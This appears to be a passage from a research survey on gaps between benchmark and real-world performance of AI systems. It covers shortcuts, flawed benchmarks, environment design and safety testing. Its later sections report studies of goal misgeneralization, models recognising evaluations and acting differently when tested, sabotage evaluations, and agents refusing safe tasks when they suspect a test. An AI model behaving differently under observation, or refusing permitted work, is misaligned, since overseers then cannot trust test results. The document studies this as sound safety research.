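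No learner could choose between the two forecasts from the early case counts alone, even though the failure looks like a lack of foresight. Choosing would require outside information, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

The problem also affects recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. On recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the similar recordings did worst. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's influence on the gaps between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

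Shortcuts and underspecification can occur together. D'Amour and colleagues used different random seeds to train copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies performed about equally well, but the correlation between a copy's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The seed can therefore affect how heavily a model relies on a shortcut such as associating jobs with a gender.

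### Faulty benchmarks and missing information

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 bug-fixing problems from SWE-bench. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, which models failed less often. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

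Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while leaked answers make it look better, so only the leaks help explain why a system with a high score disappoints its users. The two faults can also combine, because a model that has memorized the original fix is more likely to pass a test that accepts only that fix.

The problem extends beyond software. Guruprasad and colleagues cite a survey of agent benchmarks in which flaws in task set-up or scoring changed reported performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

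Even if the benchmark is sound, an agent may lack information that an experienced worker would have. Bug reports rarely include the project owners' preferences for organising code, and automated tests may not check for them. Such unstated requirements may help explain why the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected so much code that passed the tests.

In preliminary tests for their maze study, Guruprasad and colleagues measured the effect of removing information. Their three models made 45 attempts under each condition. They solved 27 mazes when they received pictures of the current state and the last three, 17 when a written summary replaced the earlier pictures, and 14 with no history.

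### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent has a 90% chance of completing ten steps but only a 37% chance of completing 100. An agent could therefore do well on short benchmark tasks and fail most long jobs, even if its skill and surroundings stayed the same.

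The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it noticed and fixed nine mistakes out of ten, its effective success rate would rise from 99% to 99.9% per step, and it would complete 90% of the 100-step tasks.

At first sight, the main maze results fit the formula. The models succeeded in 5 of 39 attempts at mazes that needed 30 actions or fewer, which corresponds to about 93% success per action. At that rate, one would expect one or two successes in the 30 attempts at mazes that needed 31 to 45 actions, and probably none in the 81 attempts at longer mazes. The models succeeded once at the mazes that needed 31 to 45 actions and never at the longer ones.

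However, among the mazes short enough to finish (45 actions or fewer), the number of gates, the unfamiliar mechanism, accounted for 25.5% of the variation in progress, while the number of actions accounted for only 1.2%. A success rate that falls with length therefore does not by itself show that small errors are adding up.

A more direct test is to prevent an agent from correcting itself along the way. In the preliminary tests, the models solved 27 of 45 mazes when they chose one action at a time, 20 when they planned several steps per turn, and 11 when they had to give the whole sequence in advance. This fits with errors accumulating, although planning a whole route is also harder in itself.

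### How well benchmark scores predict performance on shifted data

These mechanisms could give the impression that benchmark scores say almost nothing about performance elsewhere. For image classifiers, that is often untrue. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. For a wide range of shifts, the results lay close to a line of the form

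Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(benchmark accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on the benchmark score about 78%, 87% and 97% on the shifted data. Every model gets worse, but by a predictable amount, and the best model remains the best.

One of these shifts is over time. Miller and colleagues took 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. They scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst, and the line still accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models. This is evidence against the idea that time alone makes benchmark scores useless. But landscapes change slowly in appearance, and the result is weak evidence about environments where the right answers reverse.

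The relationship breaks down in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models have to detect breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Large differences between types of model remained after the researchers averaged each type over ten training runs, so randomness in training was not the only cause.

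A strong overall correlation can also hide a reversed correlation in a large share of cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The models' benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on images from a new source. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with better benchmark scores tended to do worse.

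Salaudeen and colleagues found this subset by searching for images that would lower the correlation, so a negative figure is less surprising. But they checked the result on models they had not used in the search, and the correlation stayed positive in random subsets. The search was less successful on PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

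Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, had already reported that in several datasets, models that did better on the benchmark did worse on data unlike it. They warn that researchers who choose models by benchmark score will miss the best ones in such cases. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the usual positive correlation between benchmark performance and performance on different data.

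*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the relationship appears so often because most of the test sets don't include a harmful change in a misleading cue. *ODP-Bench* (2025) gives some evidence that such cues matter. It tested methods for predicting how models will perform on shifted data, and the methods failed on datasets with strong misleading correlations.

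The predictable fall is therefore good evidence about mild shifts but much weaker evidence about shifts that break a shortcut. It also comes from classifiers, whose mistakes do not affect what they see next. The five systems in Hickok's robot trial kept the same ranking too, but five are too few to establish a general relationship for agents.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The predictions in the next table are inferences from the mechanisms, not results from the works named above. They describe what should happen to the gap between benchmark and real performance if only one cause is at work. Holding the environment still means keeping the real work as it was when the developers collected the training data. Time and history are added as inputs in both training and use.

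| Cause of the gap | Environment held still | Time and history as inputs | Learning allowed during use | More varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prospective demands | Disappears | Shrinks if training contained a pattern to learn | Shrinks, but reopens at each change until the system learns the pattern | Changes little unless the variety follows a pattern |
| Shortcut | Stays | Changes little; the date may become a new shortcut | Shrinks once feedback exposes the cue | Shrinks if the variety breaks the cue |
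| Underspecification | Stays, and differs between copies | Changes little | Shrinks, and copies become more alike | Shrinks, and copies become more alike |
| Faulty or leaked benchmark | Stays | Stays | Real performance may improve, but the score remains misleading | Real performance may improve, but the score remains misleading |
| Missing context | Stays | Shrinks if the history contains the missing facts | Shrinks as feedback supplies the facts | Changes little |
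| Accumulating errors | Stays, and grows with task length | Shrinks if the agent can see its mistakes | Shrinks as each step becomes more reliable | Shrinks if training includes recovery from mistakes |

Holding the environment still is the most useful of these tests, because the gap should disappear only if missing prospective demands caused it. Suppose an X-ray classifier does badly at a new hospital. Its developers could test it on that hospital's scans from the same years as the training data. If it does just as badly on those, change over time is not the reason. They should also weight the benchmark to match the hospital's mix of cases, as Gans recommends.

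Adding time and history is a weaker test. In the maze study, giving the models a history of recent states nearly doubled the number of mazes they solved, although the rules never changed. The history probably supplied missing context or helped the models notice their mistakes. A researcher who looked only at the improvement could easily mistake it for evidence of prospective learning.

More varied training should help with both shortcuts and underspecification, so an improvement cannot show which one caused the failure. Developers can tell them apart by retraining the system with several random seeds and testing each copy with the suspected cue reversed. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data favour the shortcut, whereas if only some fail, the data do not determine whether the system learns it.

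### Where the explanations overlap

The Future Learning Collective could reasonably claim some of these rival explanations as part of its own theory. For example, a classifier capable of causal estimation would not diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. An underspecified training process lacks the kind of constraints the Collective calls for. Curiosity could lead an agent to look for missing information, and continual learning could let it improve on the job.

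Avoiding shortcuts and learning prospectively place similar demands on training data. Invariance training needs data from several environments, because a model cannot recognise a cue as unreliable if the cue never varies in training. Prospective learning needs past data that contain a clue to the change. But a shortcut can fail without any passage of time. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach today, and fixing this requires it to learn what cows look like, which doesn't involve predicting the future.

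The cause claim becomes almost impossible to refute if prospective failures include every failure that causal knowledge, better assumptions, curiosity or further learning could have prevented. Of the rival explanations in the table, only faulty and leaked benchmarks would clearly remain separate. The white paper's phrase "part of" makes the claim even harder to refute, because it would be true even if the proposed cause explained only a tiny share of the failures.

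The comparison with animals does not make the claim more precise, because animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of the walls but were in fact smelling the paint. They recommend never crediting a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can explain its success. Researchers should likewise rule out a shortcut before they blame a failure on a lack of foresight.

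A narrower, falsifiable version of the claim is that a system does worse in real-world use than on benchmarks because it did not learn, from evidence it already had, how later tasks would differ. This is false for a given system if the entire performance gap remains when the environment doesn't change.

Researchers could also test the narrower version by training two copies of an agent on the same situations, one in a predictable order and the other in random order. Both copies would get equally varied training, but only the first could learn the pattern. If the environment then changed in the same predictable way and the first copy did no better than the second on the earliest cases after each change, practice with a predictable future would not have helped.

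## Training experiments that change the environment

If narrow training environments cause agents to fail elsewhere, agents that train in better environments should fail less. In many experiments they do, although most of the improvement is in environments that resemble the training ones. Nearly all of these experiments made training more varied, rather than giving agents a reason to learn something now that would help with a different task later.

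### Random settings and generated levels

Domain randomisation changes the environment least. Developers keep the simulator but randomly draw some of its settings, such as friction, lighting or object positions, from a range for every attempt. The agent therefore needs a policy that works across the whole range, which developers hope includes the real values. Marangola and colleagues varied friction, lighting and appearance this way for their robot arm.

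Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a case where randomizing the training environment did not prepare agents for harder tests. Each agent had to find a goal on a grid while seeing only nearby squares, and a program placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles at random during training. The trained agents did well with numbers of obstacles they had not seen in training, but they failed all 50 attempts at each of the two hardest hand-made tests, Labyrinth and Maze.

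Random placement almost never produces a corridor. If each square holds an obstacle with probability 0.3, the chance that a given row of 11 squares forms a wall with exactly one gap is 11 × 0.3¹⁰ × 0.7, or about one in 22,000. A maze needs several such walls in the right places.

Procedural generation builds each level by rules, so it can produce structures that independent random draws would miss. For example, *GrowSpace* (Hitti, Del Verme and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator in which an agent moves a lamp to steer a growing plant. Each attempt lasts 50 steps and starts with a new stem, a new target and newly scattered light particles, which the branches grow towards. The task resembles a real one, but Hitti and colleagues say they do not claim that policies will transfer easily to real plants.

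Training on tasks from one generator can teach an agent a lot about those tasks but little that helps it elsewhere. BabyAI is a grid world that generates rooms, objects and instructions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on only the easier BabyAI tasks, and its score on the harder ones rose from 47.9 to 76.1. After training on both the easier and harder tasks, the same model's score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

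### Choosing levels by regret

In unsupervised environment design, a second process proposes the training levels. It needs a measure of which levels are worth training on, and the usual choice is regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ).

Here θ is a level or setting, U is the expected reward, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy for that setting.

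Suppose a common setting comes up 95% of the time and a rare one 5% of the time.

| | Reward in the common setting | Reward in the rare setting | Average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Policy B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Training for the highest average reward favours A as long as the rare setting comes up less than 20% of the time, while training for the lowest worst-case regret favours B however rare that setting is. The better choice depends on how bad a failure would be. If a reward of 0 means a lost sale, a company might reasonably prefer A, but if it means a car crash, most people would want B.

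A developer who compared only the worst rewards would also choose B, by 8 to 0. But if we add a setting in which no policy can earn anything, such as a maze whose goal is walled in, the worst reward becomes 0 for both policies and no longer distinguishes them. Regret in the new setting is also 0 for both, because nothing better was possible, so B still has the lower worst regret. A process that designs levels to minimise the agent's reward can therefore succeed by proposing impossible mazes, which teach the agent nothing.

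Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. An adversary designs a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time. A protagonist and an antagonist each attempt the maze several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing, since both agents fail. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

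The protagonist solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their reward solved them in 10% and 0%. Dennis and colleagues also prove that if each side finds its best response to the other, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as possible, though they acknowledge that training may never reach that point. PAIRED's gain came from the choice of training levels, which supports the environment claim. But the test mazes had the same kinds of squares, obstacles and goal as the training levels, and the agents still failed most attempts.

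### Problems with estimating regret

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best policy for every level, which researchers seldom do. Many later methods therefore generate random levels and replay those with the highest estimated regret. One common estimate takes the best reward the agent has earned on a level and subtracts the agent's forecast of its reward. If the agent has never solved the level, its best reward is zero, so the estimate is low even though the true regret may be high.

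*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such estimates picked out levels that the agent could sometimes solve, using 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. It scored each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. This score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The estimate based on the best past reward had no correlation with this score and a slight correlation with the success rate itself. Agents were therefore spending much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

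Rutherford and colleagues' alternative tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and draws half of each training batch from them. When several robots had to navigate at once, the existing regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation, and the new method beat both. With a single robot, a regret-based version that could identify solvable levels and rank them by the agent's true failure rate did about as well as the new method. This suggests that regret is a sound target but that the existing methods estimated it poorly.

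The single-robot experiment also shows how an average can hide such differences. All the methods had similar success rates over 10,000 random, solvable levels, but the new method did better on each agent's hardest levels.

Replay methods still depend on a random generator to produce useful levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studied mazes that contain a key and a locked door. Most random mazes have another route to the goal, so few require the key, and those that do become harder to find by chance as the mazes grow. Mead and colleagues' generator builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it can more easily learn which of its choices caused the agent difficulty. They report that it matched or beat the replay methods in small mazes and did substantially better in large ones.

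However, their scoring gives zero to any level the agent has never solved, in order to exclude impossible ones. It may therefore also exclude levels that are merely too hard for the agent at that stage. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same principle to agents that learn the wrong goal.)

### Changing the tasks as well as the levels

Open-ended training keeps adding new challenges, and some versions change the rules and goals as well as the layout. One early system, POET, keeps a population of terrains and of simulated walkers that learn to cross them. According to Dennis and colleagues, it generates many new terrains, tests all the agents on each, and discards terrains that fail a hand-chosen reward threshold. They approximated POET as closely as they could by training a population of agents and adversaries on their own mazes. The agents learned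 to solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained with domain randomisation. This is weak evidence about POET itself, since much of its design is specific to walking, but it shows that agents don't necessarily become more skilled as the population of environments grows.

XLand-Minigrid is a grid world that varies the rules and the goal from task to task. Rutherford and colleagues used it for meta-RL, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. They trained agents with their own method, domain randomisation and a replay method, using five random seeds for each, and tested them for ten episodes on each set of rules. Their own method again did better than the other two.

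An agent that works out the rules early can use them for the rest of the task, so XLand-Minigrid demands a little future-oriented learning. But those particular rules are useless once the task is over, and the test tasks are set in the same grid world as the training tasks.

### Synthetic environments for language-model agents

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used language models to write the training environments for other language models. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes environments built from rules, such as program code, from those in which a neural network produces the response to each action. Code is more predictable because the same action in the same state has the same result.

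In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 1,000 small applications. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model generated scenarios such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario it wrote ten tasks, a database with sample records, tools for reading and changing the database (35 on average), and code to compare the database before and after an attempt. If a program crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. Generating 100 of these environments cost about $57.

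Wang and colleagues then trained models of three sizes on 526 of these applications. A language model graded each attempt, using both the database comparison and the record of the agent's actions. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. EnvScaler is a rival set of 191 synthetic environments.

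| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Same tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the application | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

The model improved on all three benchmarks without training on any of them, which is good evidence that synthetic training can carry over. The gain on real services was small in absolute terms, about eight more successes in roughly 180 tasks. On BFCLv3, most of the gain came from simple tasks. The score rose 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest function calls and only 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

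The number of environments made a large difference. A smaller model trained on only ten of the applications got much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. With 100 it did far better, and with 526 better still. But *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports generalisation beyond the training domains from a method that had only ten environments, by Wang and colleagues' count. The number required probably depends on how varied and demanding each environment is.

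Variety can also matter more than the number of problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The second model generalised better to mathematics tests.

The realism of a training environment seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped agents more with simulated science tasks than training in a more realistic household environment did. The best predictors of transfer were how much information an agent had to process and how complex the planning was. The role of planning partly supports the Future Learning Collective's emphasis on the future, though agents planned only within a single task.

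Xi and colleagues found less encouraging results when they trained ten agents, each in a single environment, using models of two sizes. The environments were the online shop, BabyAI, a question-answering task with search results, a crafting game and a simulated household. By their figures, an agent gained an average of 46 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. The average change in unfamiliar environments ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

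Even the transfer that does occur may depend heavily on the text a model learned from before this training. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), skills transfer well between mathematics, programming and science, which are common in that earlier text. Training on abstract logic, which is rarer there, brings almost no benefit in other domains.

### Training agents to learn for a later task

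An environment can be highly varied without requiring prospective learning. It may reset after every task, keep its rules fixed while the agent is acting, and contain nothing worth remembering afterwards. Wang and colleagues' agents had at most 20 turns per task and saw only the last three, so they could use older information only if they had repeated it. The smallest model scored higher on BFCLv3 when trained and tested with this three-turn limit than with the full history (64.5 against 55.4). If the tasks had often depended on early discoveries, the limit should have lowered the score.

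Some research removes these conveniences. Continual RL studies agents that keep learning as their environment changes. In reset-free RL, an agent has to continue from wherever its last action left it. In single-life RL, it gets one uninterrupted attempt. Bai and colleagues observe that work on changing environments typically still gives an agent many trials. They cite two exceptions, a 2020 paper by Kevin Lu and colleagues on reset-free lifelong learning and a 2022 paper by Annie Chen and colleagues on single-life RL.

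Bai and colleagues' foraging agents, including ProForg, also had a single life, but they never left the track they learned on. Xi and colleagues came closer to a sequence of different tasks by training language-model agents in one environment after another. The agents improved in the new environments and forgot little about the earlier ones, which is encouraging for continual learning. But each environment reset after every task and kept its own rules, and the researchers put nothing in an early environment for the agents to use in a later one. Training on a mixture of environments also worked well, so it is unclear whether the order helped the agents.

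None of these studies trained agents in an environment with added prospective demands and then measured whether they failed less in a different environment. That experiment would be the decisive test of the Future Learning Collective's proposal. Continual RL is a large field, so someone may have run a version of the experiment, but Bai and colleagues leave complex real-world environments to future work.

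Prospective demands also make training more varied, which could itself improve performance, so the experiment would need a control group that trains on the same tasks in shuffled order. Both groups would then be tested in an environment with a different pattern of change, either a physical one or one produced by a different generator.

Such a test would need about 390 independent trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. Marangola and colleagues ran at most 30 trials per policy on their robot arm.

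The usual training method for language-model agents is also a practical obstacle. Both Wang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same task and scores each against the others:

A = (R − R̄)/σ.

R is the reward for one attempt, R̄ is the average over the group and σ is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training therefore makes the successful actions more likely. If all 16 fail and receive the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In Wang and colleagues' training, the model never solved about a quarter of the tasks.

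In a world without resets, an agent meets each situation once, so there is no group of attempts to compare. Researchers could save the simulator's state and replay it 16 times, but this would bring resets back into training even if the agent didn't remember them. They could also use another training method, which might need far more experience to learn the same thing.

### What greater variety leaves out

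A generator can only vary what its designers, or the model they used, included. Zhang and colleagues point out that the code for some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes and the core of the MuJoCo physics simulator about one megabyte. A standard stereo camera on a robot produces more than ten megabytes every second. They proposed putting natural pictures into RL tasks, with separate pictures for training and testing. In one task, the agent uncovers a photograph piece by piece and has up to 20 steps to identify it. Natural pictures make what the agent sees much richer, but the rules stay as simple as before.

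Wang and colleagues' synthetic applications have similar gaps. The scenarios included no cases where the agent should refuse to act, and the reward always encouraged tool use. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests, which do include such cases, fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The tasks also started with the user already logged in, so the agents got no practice with access controls.

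Automatic generation also introduces faults. Two language models inspected 100 of the applications, and one reported bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. They rated 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, as impossible because of bugs. An agent that does everything right on an impossible task may still get no reward. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the grader identify errors caused by the environment.

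Writing the environments takes few resources compared with training in them. Each training step ran 1,024 copies at once, and Wang and colleagues used only about half of their applications because they lacked the computing power for more. Choosing levels carefully also adds to the computation. In Rutherford and colleagues' single-robot task, the stricter versions of two existing methods, which learned only from selected levels, needed two and three times as many interactions with the environment.

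Training on harder problems isn't always better, either. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* reports that a model trained only on very difficult mathematics problems can improve at those but get much worse at simpler programming tasks.

Developers can also overestimate how far a gain extends if the test comes from the same source as the training. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent trained in applications written by coding agents and tested on whole groups of capabilities excluded from training, with 160 tasks on simulated phones and 140 on simulated desktop computers. This is stricter than testing on new levels of a familiar game. But the same process produced the training and test applications, and the same language model judged success in both, so an error in the process or the judge could affect both scores in the same way. MCP-Universe avoids much of this problem by using real services.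 The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained succeeded in about 12% of MCP-Universe tasks.

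## Safety tests and how far they predict behaviour in use

Developers usually run a capability benchmark to find out what a system can do, and a safety test to infer that it will not do something. A gap between test and use is more serious for safety tests, because people may already depend on the system when it causes harm that the test missed. With a misleading coding score, the customer gets less work than expected.

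Even a perfectly realistic test gives limited evidence that something will not happen. If a system misbehaves in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent test runs all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system misbehaves in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent test runs is about 5%. A developer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But at a rate of 0.5%, a system that handles a million requests a day would misbehave 5,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use.

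### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A test can miss a danger if the right goal and a wrong one lead to the same behaviour during the test. Researchers have shown this with CoinRun, a simple platform game with automatically generated levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

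In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels with a coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. It had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the wall where the coin used to be.

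A raw score can understate this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player picks up the coin by accident, collected it 55.50% of the time, so the trained agent was hardly seeking the coin. A test on new levels from the original generator would not have exposed the problem, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of those levels.

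Langosco and colleagues argue that such a failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage while pursuing the wrong goal. Their agents only missed coins, so the experiment is evidence of how the failure arises, but not of how severe it would be elsewhere. The agents failed because the training levels allowed a shortcut, and an ability to learn for later tasks would not have revealed which goal the designers intended.

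Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it wherever it was placed.

These designers already knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers the harder case in which designers do not know this, and compares ordinary training on random levels with methods that select levels by regret. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses little average reward but has high regret in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a method that selects for high regret will keep choosing those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

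The paper proves that this works if training comes close enough to the lowest possible worst-case regret. In practice, it worked in most but not all of the experiments. With random training, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. The best regret-based method succeeded at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward in each level. With a more realistic estimate of regret, the same method did worse than random training in the most complex game. All the methods need a correct reward in the unusual levels, which designers of real systems may find hard to provide.

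### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which matters because the model may then behave differently. Recent measurements suggest that most tests are easy to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's usual tests with real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 generated the answers, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 or other automated monitors examined them.

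| Measure | Usual tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, classifies the session as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning refers to how its overseers will judge it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning includes a statement that it is in an evaluation (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The first row measures an ability, so it does not show that GPT-5.2 thought about testing while it worked. The other two rows come closer to showing this, but they cover only its written reasoning.

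A model's written reasoning may not always show that it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They measured the average difference in activity between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, then used it to distinguish ordinary chats from questions in a benchmark about honesty. At each model's best layer, the measure ranked a random chat and a random benchmark question correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did.

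The measure may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Still, if a model can represent the difference between a test and ordinary use without mentioning it, testers cannot conclude that a test was convincing just because the model didn't mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

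Evidence that awareness changes behaviour is harder to get. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic weakened the model's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been making it look safer. However, weakening the features may have had other effects too.

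Awareness can also push results the other way. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, warns that agents which perceive a safety test may refuse tasks they could have completed safely. The effect also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of limits. A single correction for awareness would therefore not make a test score accurate.

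### How realistic a test has to be

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to find out what makes a test distinguishable from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in an AI company. Another model simulated the users and the software tools' responses.

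Souly and colleagues took records of real programming work at AISI and had their simulator recreate the same tasks. When models were asked which of two records came from a test, the most accurate was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models easily recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Realistic surroundings disguised tests of ordinary work but not tests that used tasks models rarely meet in ordinary use.

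*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Souly and colleagues partly defend tests with suspicious tasks. If the same tasks came up in real work, models would presumably suspect a test there too, so their behaviour in the test might still be representative.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The absence of sabotage is reassuring about the scenarios they tried, but it is weaker evidence about a model that would sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

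Making a test more realistic can change the result even if the agent's awareness of being tested plays no part. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an automated tester that can build an agent a realistic workplace, including company databases and messaging systems. In this workplace, the agent's harm score fell from 98.6 to 88.2, but its catastrophic risk score rose from 65.7 to 83.7 because it produced more complete and usable results.

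*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the question format can also shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. None of these studies shows how realistic a test must be to be trustworthy.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Safety tests often use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate in the test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate more directly, Williams and colleagues cut off past conversations after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to its real conversations and compared the two rates.

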